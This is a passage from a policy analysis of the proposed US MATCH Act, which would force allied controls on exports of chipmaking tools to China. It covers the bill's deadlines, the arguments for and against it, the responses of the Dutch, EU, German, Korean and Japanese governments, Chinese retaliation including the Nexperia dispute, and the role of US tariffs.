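| 18 August 2027 | Decision on the Netherlands | Dutch controls satisfy Washington, or American ones must follow |
| 17 October 2027 | Decision if officials use the full extension | The same choice, two months later |
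| 21 December 2031 | The law expires | Congress has to renew it or let it lapse |

If the Dutch government has complied by August, ASML applies for licences only to that government, which will presumably refuse to license the second scanner. ASML also needs a Dutch licence to service the first. The US government checks the result but does not handle the applications.

If the Dutch government has not complied, ASML will need permission from both governments once the American rules are in force. The United States could then block the second scanner even if the Dutch approved it. The Commerce Department would also write to ASML's chief executive to set out the rules and the penalties for breaking them.

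The service contract would then depend on permission to export parts as well as permission to do the work. In the House committee's text, servicing includes calibration, repair, training, software updates and remote advice. An engineer could get a licence to visit SMIC and still lack a needed part, because the same text requires the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of covered items to factories like SMIC's, and a new laser would almost certainly be a covered item. If the final law keeps this prohibition without an exception for spare parts, licensed servicing could be limited to adjusting machines and repairing them with parts already in China.

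The Senate timetable would bring the main decision forward to 20 May 2027. A full extension would delay it to 18 August, the same date as the House version's deadline without an extension. Either way, SMIC would have months to stock up. Both versions require officials who ask for an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but an American official has little power to stop a sale that the Dutch government has licensed.

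Even generous servicing licences would save only a small part of ASML's Chinese revenue. Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* points out to investors that permission to maintain old machines does not replace orders for new ones.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that American companies should not lose business under rules that don't bind their competitors. They can point to servicing, which American rules restrict more tightly than Dutch or Japanese rules do. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to let American companies compete on equal terms and to deny China tools it cannot build itself.

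The rules are unequal, but one figure that supporters cite does not show that allies gained from this. The House investigation led by John Moolenaar found that five leading toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Three of the five are American, so the increase reflects China's growing purchases and does not show whether one country's toolmakers took sales from another's. The better evidence of backfilling concerns Tokyo Electron and suggests a much smaller sum.

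Sponsors also argue that diplomacy has been given enough time. The United States has repeatedly tightened its own rules first and given its allies time to follow. ChinaTalk writes that Congress now considers this grace period over. But the Commerce Department has made no major update to its controls on chips or tools since December 2024, and it has cut back its officials' contact with foreign governments. The allies may have moved slowly since then partly because Washington stopped pressing them.

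A deadline after which the United States would impose its own controls could restart those talks. Dutch and Japanese officials have little reason to accept a costly control while they think Washington might stop pressing for it. With a deadline, they would have to write the rules themselves or let the Commerce Department write them. Both governments might prefer to keep the licensing decisions, as the Dutch did with the NXT:1980i.

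That precedent supports the sponsors more than the newsletter Amuse on X acknowledges. The newsletter cites it as proof that the president already has enough flexibility, but Washington had announced a specific claim over Dutch machines that would lapse once the Dutch imposed their own controls, and they did so within a year. The case involved only one class of machine, though, and the Dutch controls required a licence, so the government could still approve sales. Governments may resist much harder when they have to promise to refuse sales.

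The MATCH Act would also set minimum controls that only Congress could remove before they expired. A president can currently relax controls on tools in return for a concession from Beijing, as the administration did with another export rule during the trade truce. The minimum controls would also give allies some protection, since they would be less likely to give up sales to China and then see the United States let its own companies resume sales there.

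The House committee's text also includes an assurance that nothing in it is to be read as requiring controls on American toolmakers that allied countries do not match in practice. This is hard to reconcile with another provision, which requires new American rules by day 240 whether or not the allies have complied. If an ally resisted successfully, American toolmakers could cite the assurance to argue for looser rules at home.

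### The case against it

#### Is it lawful?

Under international law, a state may generally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do. It may sometimes also act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. But it has no generally accepted right to regulate a foreign company only because the company's product has some connection with that state's technology. The European Community objected to American controls on this ground in the pipeline dispute of 1982.

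American officials can answer that companies receive American technology subject to conditions, and that a company that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. This is persuasive for a light source that Cymer exports under a licence naming its permitted uses. It is much less persuasive for a scanner that is covered only because a chip in its electronics was made in a Taiwanese factory with American equipment, because ASML and the chip's seller may never have agreed to any American condition. The bill also covers security threats that the Dutch government assesses differently, which weakens the argument that the United States is acting in self-defence.

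The House committee's text proposes another way to restrict servicing. It refers to General Prohibition 10, an American rule against servicing or otherwise dealing in goods after learning that someone exported them illegally. The rule fits a machine smuggled into China, but the Commerce Department would have to stretch it to cover one that ASML sold years ago with every licence it needed.

None of this would necessarily stop the law from working inside the United States. American courts generally apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with international law. The House committee's text also keeps an exemption that shields export-control rules from most of the court challenges that regulations ordinarily face. ASML has factories, staff and major customers in the United States, so it could not easily ignore a penalty. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis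 by the consultancy Capstone, calls the bill a "step-change" in the foreign reach of American export law.

A Dutch licence would allow ASML to sell a machine but not require it to, so ASML could obey both the Dutch and US governments by refusing the sale. If ASML had already signed a contract, however, the Chinese customer could ask a court to enforce it, as a customer of Sensor Nederland did in 1982.

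#### Would it tie the president's hands?

Amuse on X argues that the MATCH Act would strengthen one threat but weaken every offer that depends on the president's discretion. It imagines the Dutch proposing to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese factories, share intelligence about customers, and let Washington verify compliance. In return, the Dutch would keep judging sales to certain older factories case by case. A president might reasonably prefer this to a wider ban that took longer to work, but under the act he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls.

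The example shows a real drawback. Verification is one of the weakest parts of the current arrangement, but the bill gives an ally no credit for offering it unless the ally also adopts the required controls. The House committee's text also bars officials from using the extension to accept weaker rules.

The bill would still leave the administration some discretion. Officials decide whether an ally's controls have the same practical effect, and a presumption of denial allows exceptions. The June amendment would let them keep their certification confidential. An ally could then make promises that Beijing would not see, and an administration that wanted a deal could judge the ally's controls generously. That discretion also makes the threat less certain. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to spare equipment for older chips, and Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial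 cu SUA*, relaying a report by Politico, says officials told Europeans the bill was the work of Congress. An ally might conclude that the administration would enforce the law reluctantly.

On 16 October, SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking tools, raised a related objection together with two broader business groups, the National Foreign Trade Council and the National Association of Manufacturers. They warned senators that technical definitions in a law go out of date. The House committee's annual review only partly solves this problem, because officials can add tools but cannot remove anything from the minimum list.

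#### Would toolmakers remove American parts?

Foreign companies may respond to American controls by buying parts elsewhere. The ordinary rule covers a foreign-made machine only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of it, so a toolmaker whose machine has 30 percent can avoid the rule by replacing a small share of that content. If the threshold is zero, the toolmaker has to replace every controlled American part.

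A complete redesign would be slow and might not work. ASML would have to replace or relocate Cymer's production and find chips with no presumed link to American technology. Such chips would be hard to find outside China. The bill's definition therefore discourages toolmakers from removing American parts in the short run, because doing so would not free them from US controls.

Toolmakers have a stronger incentive to replace American parts in the longer run. A toolmaker that buys its light sources or power generators outside the United States is less exposed if Washington withholds parts, even if the Commerce Department still claims jurisdiction over the finished machine. Its government could then resist that claim more easily. American suppliers could also lose orders for machines bound for Taiwan or South Korea, because a company is unlikely to design separate versions of a complex tool for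 China and everyone else. The five-year expiry reduces this danger somewhat, because a redesign that takes five years is worthwhile only if the company expects Congress to renew the law.

### Would compelled alignment be a regime?

The MATCH Act could produce matching controls without creating a common regime. The U.S. government would define the tools, choose the factories, judge the allies' rules and restore its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had weakened its rules. The June amendment would require officials to consult allies during the review, but allies would have no vote and, unlike CoCom's members, no power to object to an American sale.

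The bill would place most of the obligations on the allies, but it would also bind the United States to control its own tools. An ally could cite that commitment but could not enforce it. The bill also would not create a forum where the three governments could compare licensing decisions, share evidence about Chinese factories or settle disputes over whether a part mattered.

Controls that allies adopted under American pressure would last only as long as the pressure did, unless the allies came to want them for their own reasons. A Dutch government that acted only to keep Washington out of its licensing would have a motive to loosen its rules when the American law expired. The Senate bill's opening section likewise describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best and most sustainable path to alignment. Both chambers' texts would require officials to assess such incentives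 for allies, but neither provides any.

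## What do the supplier governments want, and how can Beijing press them?

Under the MATCH Act, allied governments would have to tighten their own controls or let Washington apply American rules to their companies. The Dutch government and the EU have protested publicly, while Japan has stayed quiet. All three already restrict advanced chipmaking tools and share at least part of the American aim. They disagree with Washington about who should decide on a sale, and the Dutch also disagree about how many sales to refuse. They must also consider Beijing, which has used its own export controls against the Netherlands and Japan since October 2025.

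### The Netherlands

The Dutch government explains its position most fully in two sets of written answers to parliament. On 12 May the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), wrote in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. He called the Dutch approach "surgical", meaning it targets weapons proliferation and particular undesirable uses. He objected mainly to the bill's reach. He argued that each country is responsible for its own export-control law, so the Netherlands opposes foreign laws that govern Dutch companies. He also warned that broad restrictions could cut toolmakers' revenue and weaken their market position.

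According to the second set, dated 15 June, the bill would require an ally to adopt controls on specific countries and treat refusal as the default for every application (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). This conflicts with the Dutch practice of judging each application on its merits.

This second disagreement would remain even if Washington dropped its claim over Dutch companies. Suppose a Chinese factory that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars wants to buy an immersion machine. A Dutch official could approve the sale after concluding that military use was unlikely. An American official applying a presumption of denial would refuse it, partly because the factory could later use the machine for advanced chips. The two sides also differ somewhat in their aims, because the bill's sponsors want to limit what China can make, whereas the Dutch government wants to prevent certain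 uses.

The Dutch government's objection to broader refusals is mainly a political choice, because the legal obstacle is smaller than it appears from the minister's answers. The government has judged applications case by case and has never allowed an EUV machine to go to China. It could treat immersion machines the same way and still judge each application individually.

The Dutch government's language hardened in November as the Match Act moved closer to passing. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. His priority was to get the act out of the defence bill (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). He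 admitted that the defence bill would probably pass, so his government was also preparing for the act to pass (Metro, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Parliament broadly supports the government. Mpanzu Bamenga, a member from Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters, proposed that the Netherlands press the European Commission for a joint public rejection of the American measures against ASML. He complained that a single small American screw could give Washington a say over a whole machine, according to Omroep Brabant's *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen*. Another member, Hoogeveen, wanted parliament to write to Congress.

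Sjoerdsma also accuses Washington of a double standard for asking allies to stop selling chipmaking tools to China while letting American companies sell it advanced AI chips. Nvidia is allowed to sell them if it gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. The two policies could be consistent, since Washington could allow chip sales partly to keep China from making its own. But ASML would still lose its Chinese customers while Nvidia kept its own. J.P. Morgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

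### The European Union

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, backed the Dutch on 30 November, after a meeting of trade ministers in Brussels. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He said the EU was ready to coordinate more closely with Washington "on an equal footing". He also said the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technology, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026).

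Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*.

Šefčovič also said that European controls worked and that there was "no leakage". Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the Dutch government does not disclose how many licence applications it refuses. The claim also does not address the sponsors' main complaint, which is about sales that European law allows. ASML, for example, supplied a part to a Chinese military research institute in 2024 and said it needed no licence.

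The Commission can speak for the EU on trade, but it cannot promise Washington that the Netherlands will refuse a sale. It maintains the common control list, while national authorities decide on licences, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A deal between Washington and Brussels could therefore add tools to the list without settling whether SMIC could buy them. The EU cannot offer China licences itself either. At talks in Beijing in October 2026, it offered to work with national authorities on priority licences for exports to China, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026).

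Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal, Sweden and Ireland have supported the Dutch. Poland's deputy minister for economic development, Michał Baranowski, urged the EU and the United States to work together on China instead of threatening each other. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that France would not "react impulsively". The EU has two instruments that could apply.

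#### The blocking statute

The blocking statute is a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The EU adopted it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It covers only laws listed in its annex, but the Commission can add a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The Commission used this power in 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran.

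If the Commission added the MATCH Act, ASML could no longer obey the American law by refusing Chinese orders. It would have to inform the Commission within 30 days if the law affected its business. European courts would not enforce American penalties based on the law, and ASML could sue to recover losses the law had caused. It could also ask the Commission for permission to comply with the law if not complying would seriously harm ASML or the EU.

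The statute cannot stop Washington from fining ASML's subsidiaries in the United States or cutting off its supply of American parts. The French oil company Total left Iran in 2018 despite the statute because it could not risk its American business. The statute could even make ASML's position worse. Without it, the company can obey both governments by not selling, but with it, ASML could be fined in Europe for refusing a sale and in the United States for making one.

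A company might try to avoid the conflict by refusing the order for commercial reasons. In a 2021 case about an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it wasn't. A Chinese chipmaker could use the same argument against ASML in a Dutch court. That argument would fail if the Dutch government had refused the licence, since ASML would then be obeying Dutch law.

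#### The anti-coercion instrument

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond to the foreign government instead of restricting its own companies. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit, because Washington would restrict Dutch exports unless the Dutch government changed its rules. The threat would still be meant to change Dutch policy, even though American officials would say they were protecting national security.

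The Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. The Council then decides whether there is coercion, usually within eight to ten weeks. The Commission must seek a negotiated solution before imposing countermeasures, which can include tariffs, limits on exports or investment, and exclusion from public contracts. If the US act became law on 21 December 2026 and the Commission began investigating that day, the Council could decide by about the end of June 2027. Under the House version, Washington's decision on the Netherlands would be due on 18 August, leaving about seven weeks to negotiate.

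No single country could veto the Council's decision, which needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the six governments that have publicly supported it represent about 46 percent. They would need at least eight more states, and some of the six might hesitate to retaliate against the United States.

Sjoerdsma refused in June to speculate about using either instrument. By late November he wanted the EU to quickly examine how it could protect itself. Šefčovič has also announced a new tool to restrict access to the EU's market, with details due in the second week of December, according to 聯合新聞網's *關切美出口管制法案 歐盟促透過對等協商達共識*. He presented it as a response to the use of trade and supply chains as weapons, and did not link it to the MATCH Act.

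### Germany and South Korea

Germany's stake comes mainly from two of ASML's suppliers. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's DUV and EUV machines, so it would lose orders if ASML sold fewer immersion DUV machines. It has warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies and could disrupt supply chains. Trumpf makes lasers for the light sources in EUV machines, which ASML cannot sell to China anyway. But Trumpf also makes radio-frequency generators, and under the House committee's text, officials would have to consider controls on those.

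The German government had already discussed export controls with Beijing. In a joint statement of February 2026, each side acknowledged the other's concerns, according to GMT8 Press' *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Federal Republic* (2026). Germany was worried about Chinese export controls, and China about those on high-tech products. The statement did not commit either side to change its rules.

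South Korea's position differs because its companies mostly buy chipmaking tools. Samsung and SK hynix own large memory factories in China and need to keep upgrading them. Since late 2025 Washington has replaced their open-ended permission to bring in American tools with yearly approvals, according to 경향신문's *더 강해진 미 대중 반도체 수출통제 법안…동맹국에 ‘수출통제 일치’ 요구*. The House committee's text exempts existing foreign-owned factories, but the companies would still depend on how officials applied the exemption.

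The two companies could also gain from the bill. Stricter controls would slow CXMT and YMTC, their Chinese competitors in memory (고, 2026, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*). South Korea therefore has a commercial reason to support tighter controls as long as its own factories are exempt, whereas for the Netherlands they mostly mean lost sales.

### Japan

Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure as ASML, and Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. But neither Japan's economy ministry nor its toolmakers have campaigned publicly against the bill as the Dutch have. Outsiders have to infer Japan's position from its existing rules and its complaints about China's rules.

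The ministry's rules, like the Dutch ones, name no target country. The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, publicly defended this principle in September 2026, when he said that Chinese export rules "targeting only Japan run counter to international trade practices", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*. Japan would weaken that complaint if it published a control aimed only at China. It could more easily keep its neutral wording and privately refuse more applications to export to China.

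Japan probably keeps quiet mainly because of defence. China is its neighbour and military rival, and Japan depends on American forces stationed on its territory. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that Washington's apparently accommodating attitude to Moscow makes Europeans suspicious. So Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to share the American aim and to settle disagreements in private.

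Japan's toolmakers also have less uniform commercial interests than the Dutch ones. Tokyo Electron would lose Chinese sales under the bill, but so would its American competitors. If it protested loudly, it might draw attention to the orders it took after American companies had to withdraw. Nikon would lose any chance to sell immersion machines to Chinese factories that could no longer buy ASML's. Canon makes neither immersion nor EUV machines. Its machines that print with light are older types, which American officials could add to the list. It also sells a newer machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of printing them with light.

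Speaking out also carries risks, since opposing the bill could annoy Washington and supporting it could provoke Beijing. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota reportedly worried that Beijing would cut off minerals the company needed for its cars. Japan, unlike the Netherlands, does not belong to the EU, whose 27 members could respond together.

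#### Chinese measures against Japan

Since January 2026 Beijing has imposed trade restrictions on Japan over a different issue, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's November 2025 remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan. The table lists the restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 6 January | Ban on dual-use exports to Japanese military users, or for any use that would strengthen Japan's military |
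| 24 February | 20 organisations added to the control list, including a Mitsubishi shipbuilder, and 20 to the watch list, including Subaru |
| 29 June | 20 more on each list, including defence research institutes and the drone maker Terra Drone |
| 7 September | Importers of Japanese dichlorosilane must pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent |

Japan protested the January ban the same day and demanded its withdrawal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Revoke Dual-Use Goods Export Ban* (2026). Officials feared the ban would cover semiconductors and rare earths.

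China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) explains that organisations on the control list may not receive any dual-use goods from China, while those on the watch list face closer checks. Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry put companies on the watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods and for what. Washington gives similar reasons for some of its restrictions on Chinese companies.

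The September measure, a 99.2 percent deposit on Japanese dichlorosilane, comes closest to chipmaking. Deposition tools use this gas to lay down films containing silicon. A Chinese buyer of $100 worth must now put up $199.20, which hurts Japanese suppliers and any Chinese chipmaker that cannot easily replace them. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking* (2026) reported that Japan protested again.

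Beijing did not announce any of the measures as a response to Japan's controls on tools. But Japan has already suffered some of the retaliation that might otherwise have deterred it from cooperating more closely with Washington, so it now has less to lose by doing so. Beijing could still go further by restricting supplies to Japan's toolmakers.

### China's other means of pressure

#### Raw materials

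China produces almost all of the world's gallium and most of its refined germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on immersion machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for both metals. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington issued a large update to its chip controls, and suspended that ban in November 2025 during a trade truce.

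Rare earths give Beijing wider influence because they go into strong magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery, including the motors that position wafers inside a lithography machine. China began requiring licences for seven of these metals in April 2025. In October it announced that certain magnets and materials made abroad would also need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, a rule much like Washington's own controls on foreign-made goods. Officials would review applications for uses related to advanced chips, or the tools to make them, case by case. Beijing suspended the rule in November 2025, before its provisions on foreign-made goods took effect.

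A licence requirement is more flexible than a ban, because officials can slow deliveries to one country without announcing anything, or speed them up as a reward. In October 2026 China said it was willing to keep a "green channel" for licences to export rare earths and magnets to the EU, according to Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls*. In the same joint statement, the EU offered to help with dual-use licences for China. The statement did not make either promise conditional on the other, but an EU government that blocked more tool exports to China would now have to consider its rare-earth supply.

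This pressure weakens if customers find other suppliers. After China held back rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. But that took years, and a factory cut off from rare earth magnets may have only weeks of stock.

#### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

IO+ reports that China also adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. In his June answers, Sjoerdsma described a decree against foreign laws that Beijing considers unlawfully extraterritorial. It allows countermeasures, which may also apply outside China, and Beijing has announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws. Sjoerdsma would not speculate about the effect on Dutch companies.

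Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain an immersion machine at SMIC. If the Dutch government refuses the necessary licence, ASML can answer that it is obeying its own country's law. If the Dutch government allows the work and only an American rule forbids it, ASML is a much clearer target for the decree. Beijing could put ASML on the list, and SMIC could claim damages. If Brussels had also added the American law to the blocking statute, European and Chinese law would both forbid ASML to obey the American rule.

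Dutch controls would therefore give ASML some legal protection in China, though it might be incomplete, since Beijing could still say that a Dutch rule adopted under American pressure helps carry out an American law. Beijing would also have a practical reason not to punish ASML severely, since Chinese chipmakers need its parts and engineers. Dutch companies in other industries might be easier targets.

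### The Nexperia case

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, shows how quickly Beijing can hurt a supplier country through one company. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, including Nexperia.

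The next day the Dutch economy minister intervened under the Goods Availability Act, a law for protecting essential supplies. Karremans (2025) told parliament in *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris* that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive had been moving production, money and technology to a factory he owned. The order let the minister block decisions that would harm the company. It did not transfer ownership, and normal production could continue. On 1 October other Nexperia directors asked an Amsterdam court to investigate the chief executive for mismanagement, and the court suspended him.

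China replied on 4 October by requiring licences for all Nexperia products made there. Nexperia manufactures many of its chips in Europe but sends most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. Beijing could therefore hold up chips manufactured in Europe. The chips cost very little each, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them, and production lines in Europe and elsewhere were soon at risk.

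Beijing relaxed the measure within a month. On 1 November it announced exemptions for eligible orders (Zhong, 2025). A week later it agreed to receive Dutch officials for talks, though it still blamed their government for the disruption (CGTN, 2025). Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November (Fudan University, 2025). On 19 November Karremans suspended his order.

The dispute over who controls the company continued. When Sjoerdsma visited Beijing in July 2026, the two governments agreed to create good conditions for the companies to negotiate a settlement, according to MLex (2026). In November a Dutch court allowed its appointed officials to look for outside investors and barred Wingtech from interfering. Wingtech plans to appeal, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

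Karremans insisted that his order was not directed at China and that American officials had played no part in it. Beijing had some reason to doubt him, because minutes quoted in the Amsterdam court's judgment show American officials telling the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The minutes do not prove that Washington caused the intervention, which Karremans attributed to new evidence from September. Still, the episode shows that a supplier government can face retaliation for a decision it considers its own.

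China's pressure worked only in part. The Dutch government suspended its order, and Karremans wrote that the government was very unlikely to use the law again. But Wingtech did not regain control, partly because the case had passed to a court the government could not direct. Beijing also eased its controls before the order ended, which suggests it did not want a long stoppage either.

ASML is less exposed to this tactic, because it builds its machines in Europe and no European industry depends on finished goods from an ASML plant in China. Beijing would have to use something else against the Netherlands, such as rare earths or another Dutch company. Retaliation can also spread to countries that had no part in the original decision, as it did in the Nexperia case. German carmakers needed Nexperia's chips as much as Dutch companies did, so other EU governments had a reason to want a quick settlement.

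### What the Dutch and Chinese agreed in November 2026

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 25 November. In their joint statement, the *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they "reaffirmed the importance of the bilateral export control consultations", which already existed, and agreed to keep discussing semiconductor technology through existing channels. The statement contains no promise about licences or retaliation.

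The day after the meeting, Sjoerdsma told parliament that he did not expect China to punish the Netherlands if the MATCH Act passed. His impression from talks with Chinese ministers was that they understood the decision lay with Washington. But on 17 November China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" against American restrictions, and IO+ reports that observers expect Beijing to limit supplies of raw materials to both the United States and Europe.

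Even if Sjoerdsma is right, his impression concerns only controls that the United States imposes on Dutch companies. Beijing might react differently if the Dutch government adopted equally strict controls itself to avoid the American ones. The Netherlands would then keep control of its licensing, but it could no longer tell Beijing that Washington had made the decision.

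## How do US tariffs affect allied cooperation on export controls?

Since April 2025, the United States has imposed new tariffs on the countries it wants to join its export controls. Observers disagree about whether the tariffs help it persuade these allies or make them less willing to cooperate. There is little evidence for either view. Allied governments have kept adding chipmaking tools to their control lists, but none is known to have adopted a control in return for a lower tariff.

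### Tariffs on the EU, Japan and South Korea

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of 20 percent on the EU, 24 percent on Japan and 25 percent on South Korea. A week later he lowered them to 10 percent to allow time for talks. All three negotiated a rate of 15 percent that summer. In return Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, according to *U.S. Japan Trade Relations* (2025), a summary of the American order. South Korea promised $350 billion, and the EU said it expected its companies to invest $600 billion.

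The legal basis of the tariffs has changed twice. Trump first relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorise tariffs. According to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026), he then used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff for up to 150 days. When that tariff expired on 24 July, the administration turned to Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices. It found that 60 economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour.

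| Period | Legal basis | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 – February 2026 | IEEPA | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| February – July 2026 | Section 122 | 10% on top of normal duty | 10% on top of normal duty | 10% on top of normal duty |
| Since 24 July 2026 | Section 301, forced labour | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Proposed on 25 November 2026 | Section 301, excess industrial capacity | 15% cap | 15% cap | 15% cap |

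The rates for the EU and Japan, and South Korea's current and proposed rates, include the normal customs duty, except under Section 122. The current rates come from *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that the proposed tariffs cannot take effect until after a public hearing on 25 January 2027.

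#### Chips and chipmaking tools

The US usually uses Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which concerns national security, to impose tariffs on particular industries. The Commerce Department's Section 232 investigation of semiconductors also covered chipmaking tools, according to *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (Ransdell, 2026). But the 25 percent tariff that Trump announced on 14 January 2026 applies only to a narrow group of AI chips, with exemptions for American data centres, research and several other uses.

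Trump left open the possibility of a broader tariff. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was due to review the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, but the government had not published a review by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September Lutnick said he wanted a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

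The administration exempted chipmaking tools from the forced-labour tariff. The exemption does not cover Section 232 tariffs, and on 28 October Trump issued a new proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026).

A tariff on tools would be a weak threat against the Netherlands. At 15 percent, it would add $27 million to the price of a $180 million EUV machine, and chipmakers building factories in the United States would probably pay most of that because only ASML sells these machines. Japan is more exposed, since buyers of Tokyo Electron's etching tools can often buy from an American company instead.

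### What the trade deals include on export controls

The EU and the United States agreed in August 2025 to cooperate on "inbound and outbound investment reviews and export controls", but they set no deadline and named no products (European Commission, *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework*, 2025, point 19). The EU also plans to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" (point 5). That passage follows a plan to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, so it is mainly about keeping those chips from leaking to other countries, and it does not mention the chipmaking tools that Europe sells.

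The German Marshall Fund (2025), a think tank, concluded that the statement would not automatically align European rules with American ones. It also reported that Washington would ease its limits on European exports of tools with American parts in return for closer alignment. The published statement does not include that promise. It says only that Washington will "endeavour to facilitate such exports", apparently meaning exports of American AI chips. The EU had also expected the list of goods exempt from the extra tariff to include chipmaking tools, but the final version did not.

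In Japan's case, the tariffs changed little. In February 2025, before they began, the American and Japanese leaders agreed to keep discussing how to align policies on sensitive technologies, "including through export controls" (GovInfo, 2025). According to the American summary from September, after the tariff deal, the two countries committed to "cooperate on investment security and export controls", which is no more specific than the February wording. The Japanese government's *Joint Statement on the Framework Agreement between the United States and Japan* (Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, 2025) does not mention export controls. It mentions chipmaking tools only in an American promise that any Section 232 tariff on Japanese tools would be no higher than on any other country's.

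South Korea and the United States agreed to "strengthen economic and national security alignment" in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). Their examples of this alignment include investment rules and duty evasion, but not export controls.

In July 2026, eleven months after the EU-US trade deal, BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) were still calling on both sides to strengthen cooperation on export controls "as envisaged in the Framework Agreement".

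### Do tariffs give Washington leverage?

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. An allied government would lose more from a high American tariff than from giving up its toolmakers' sales to China.
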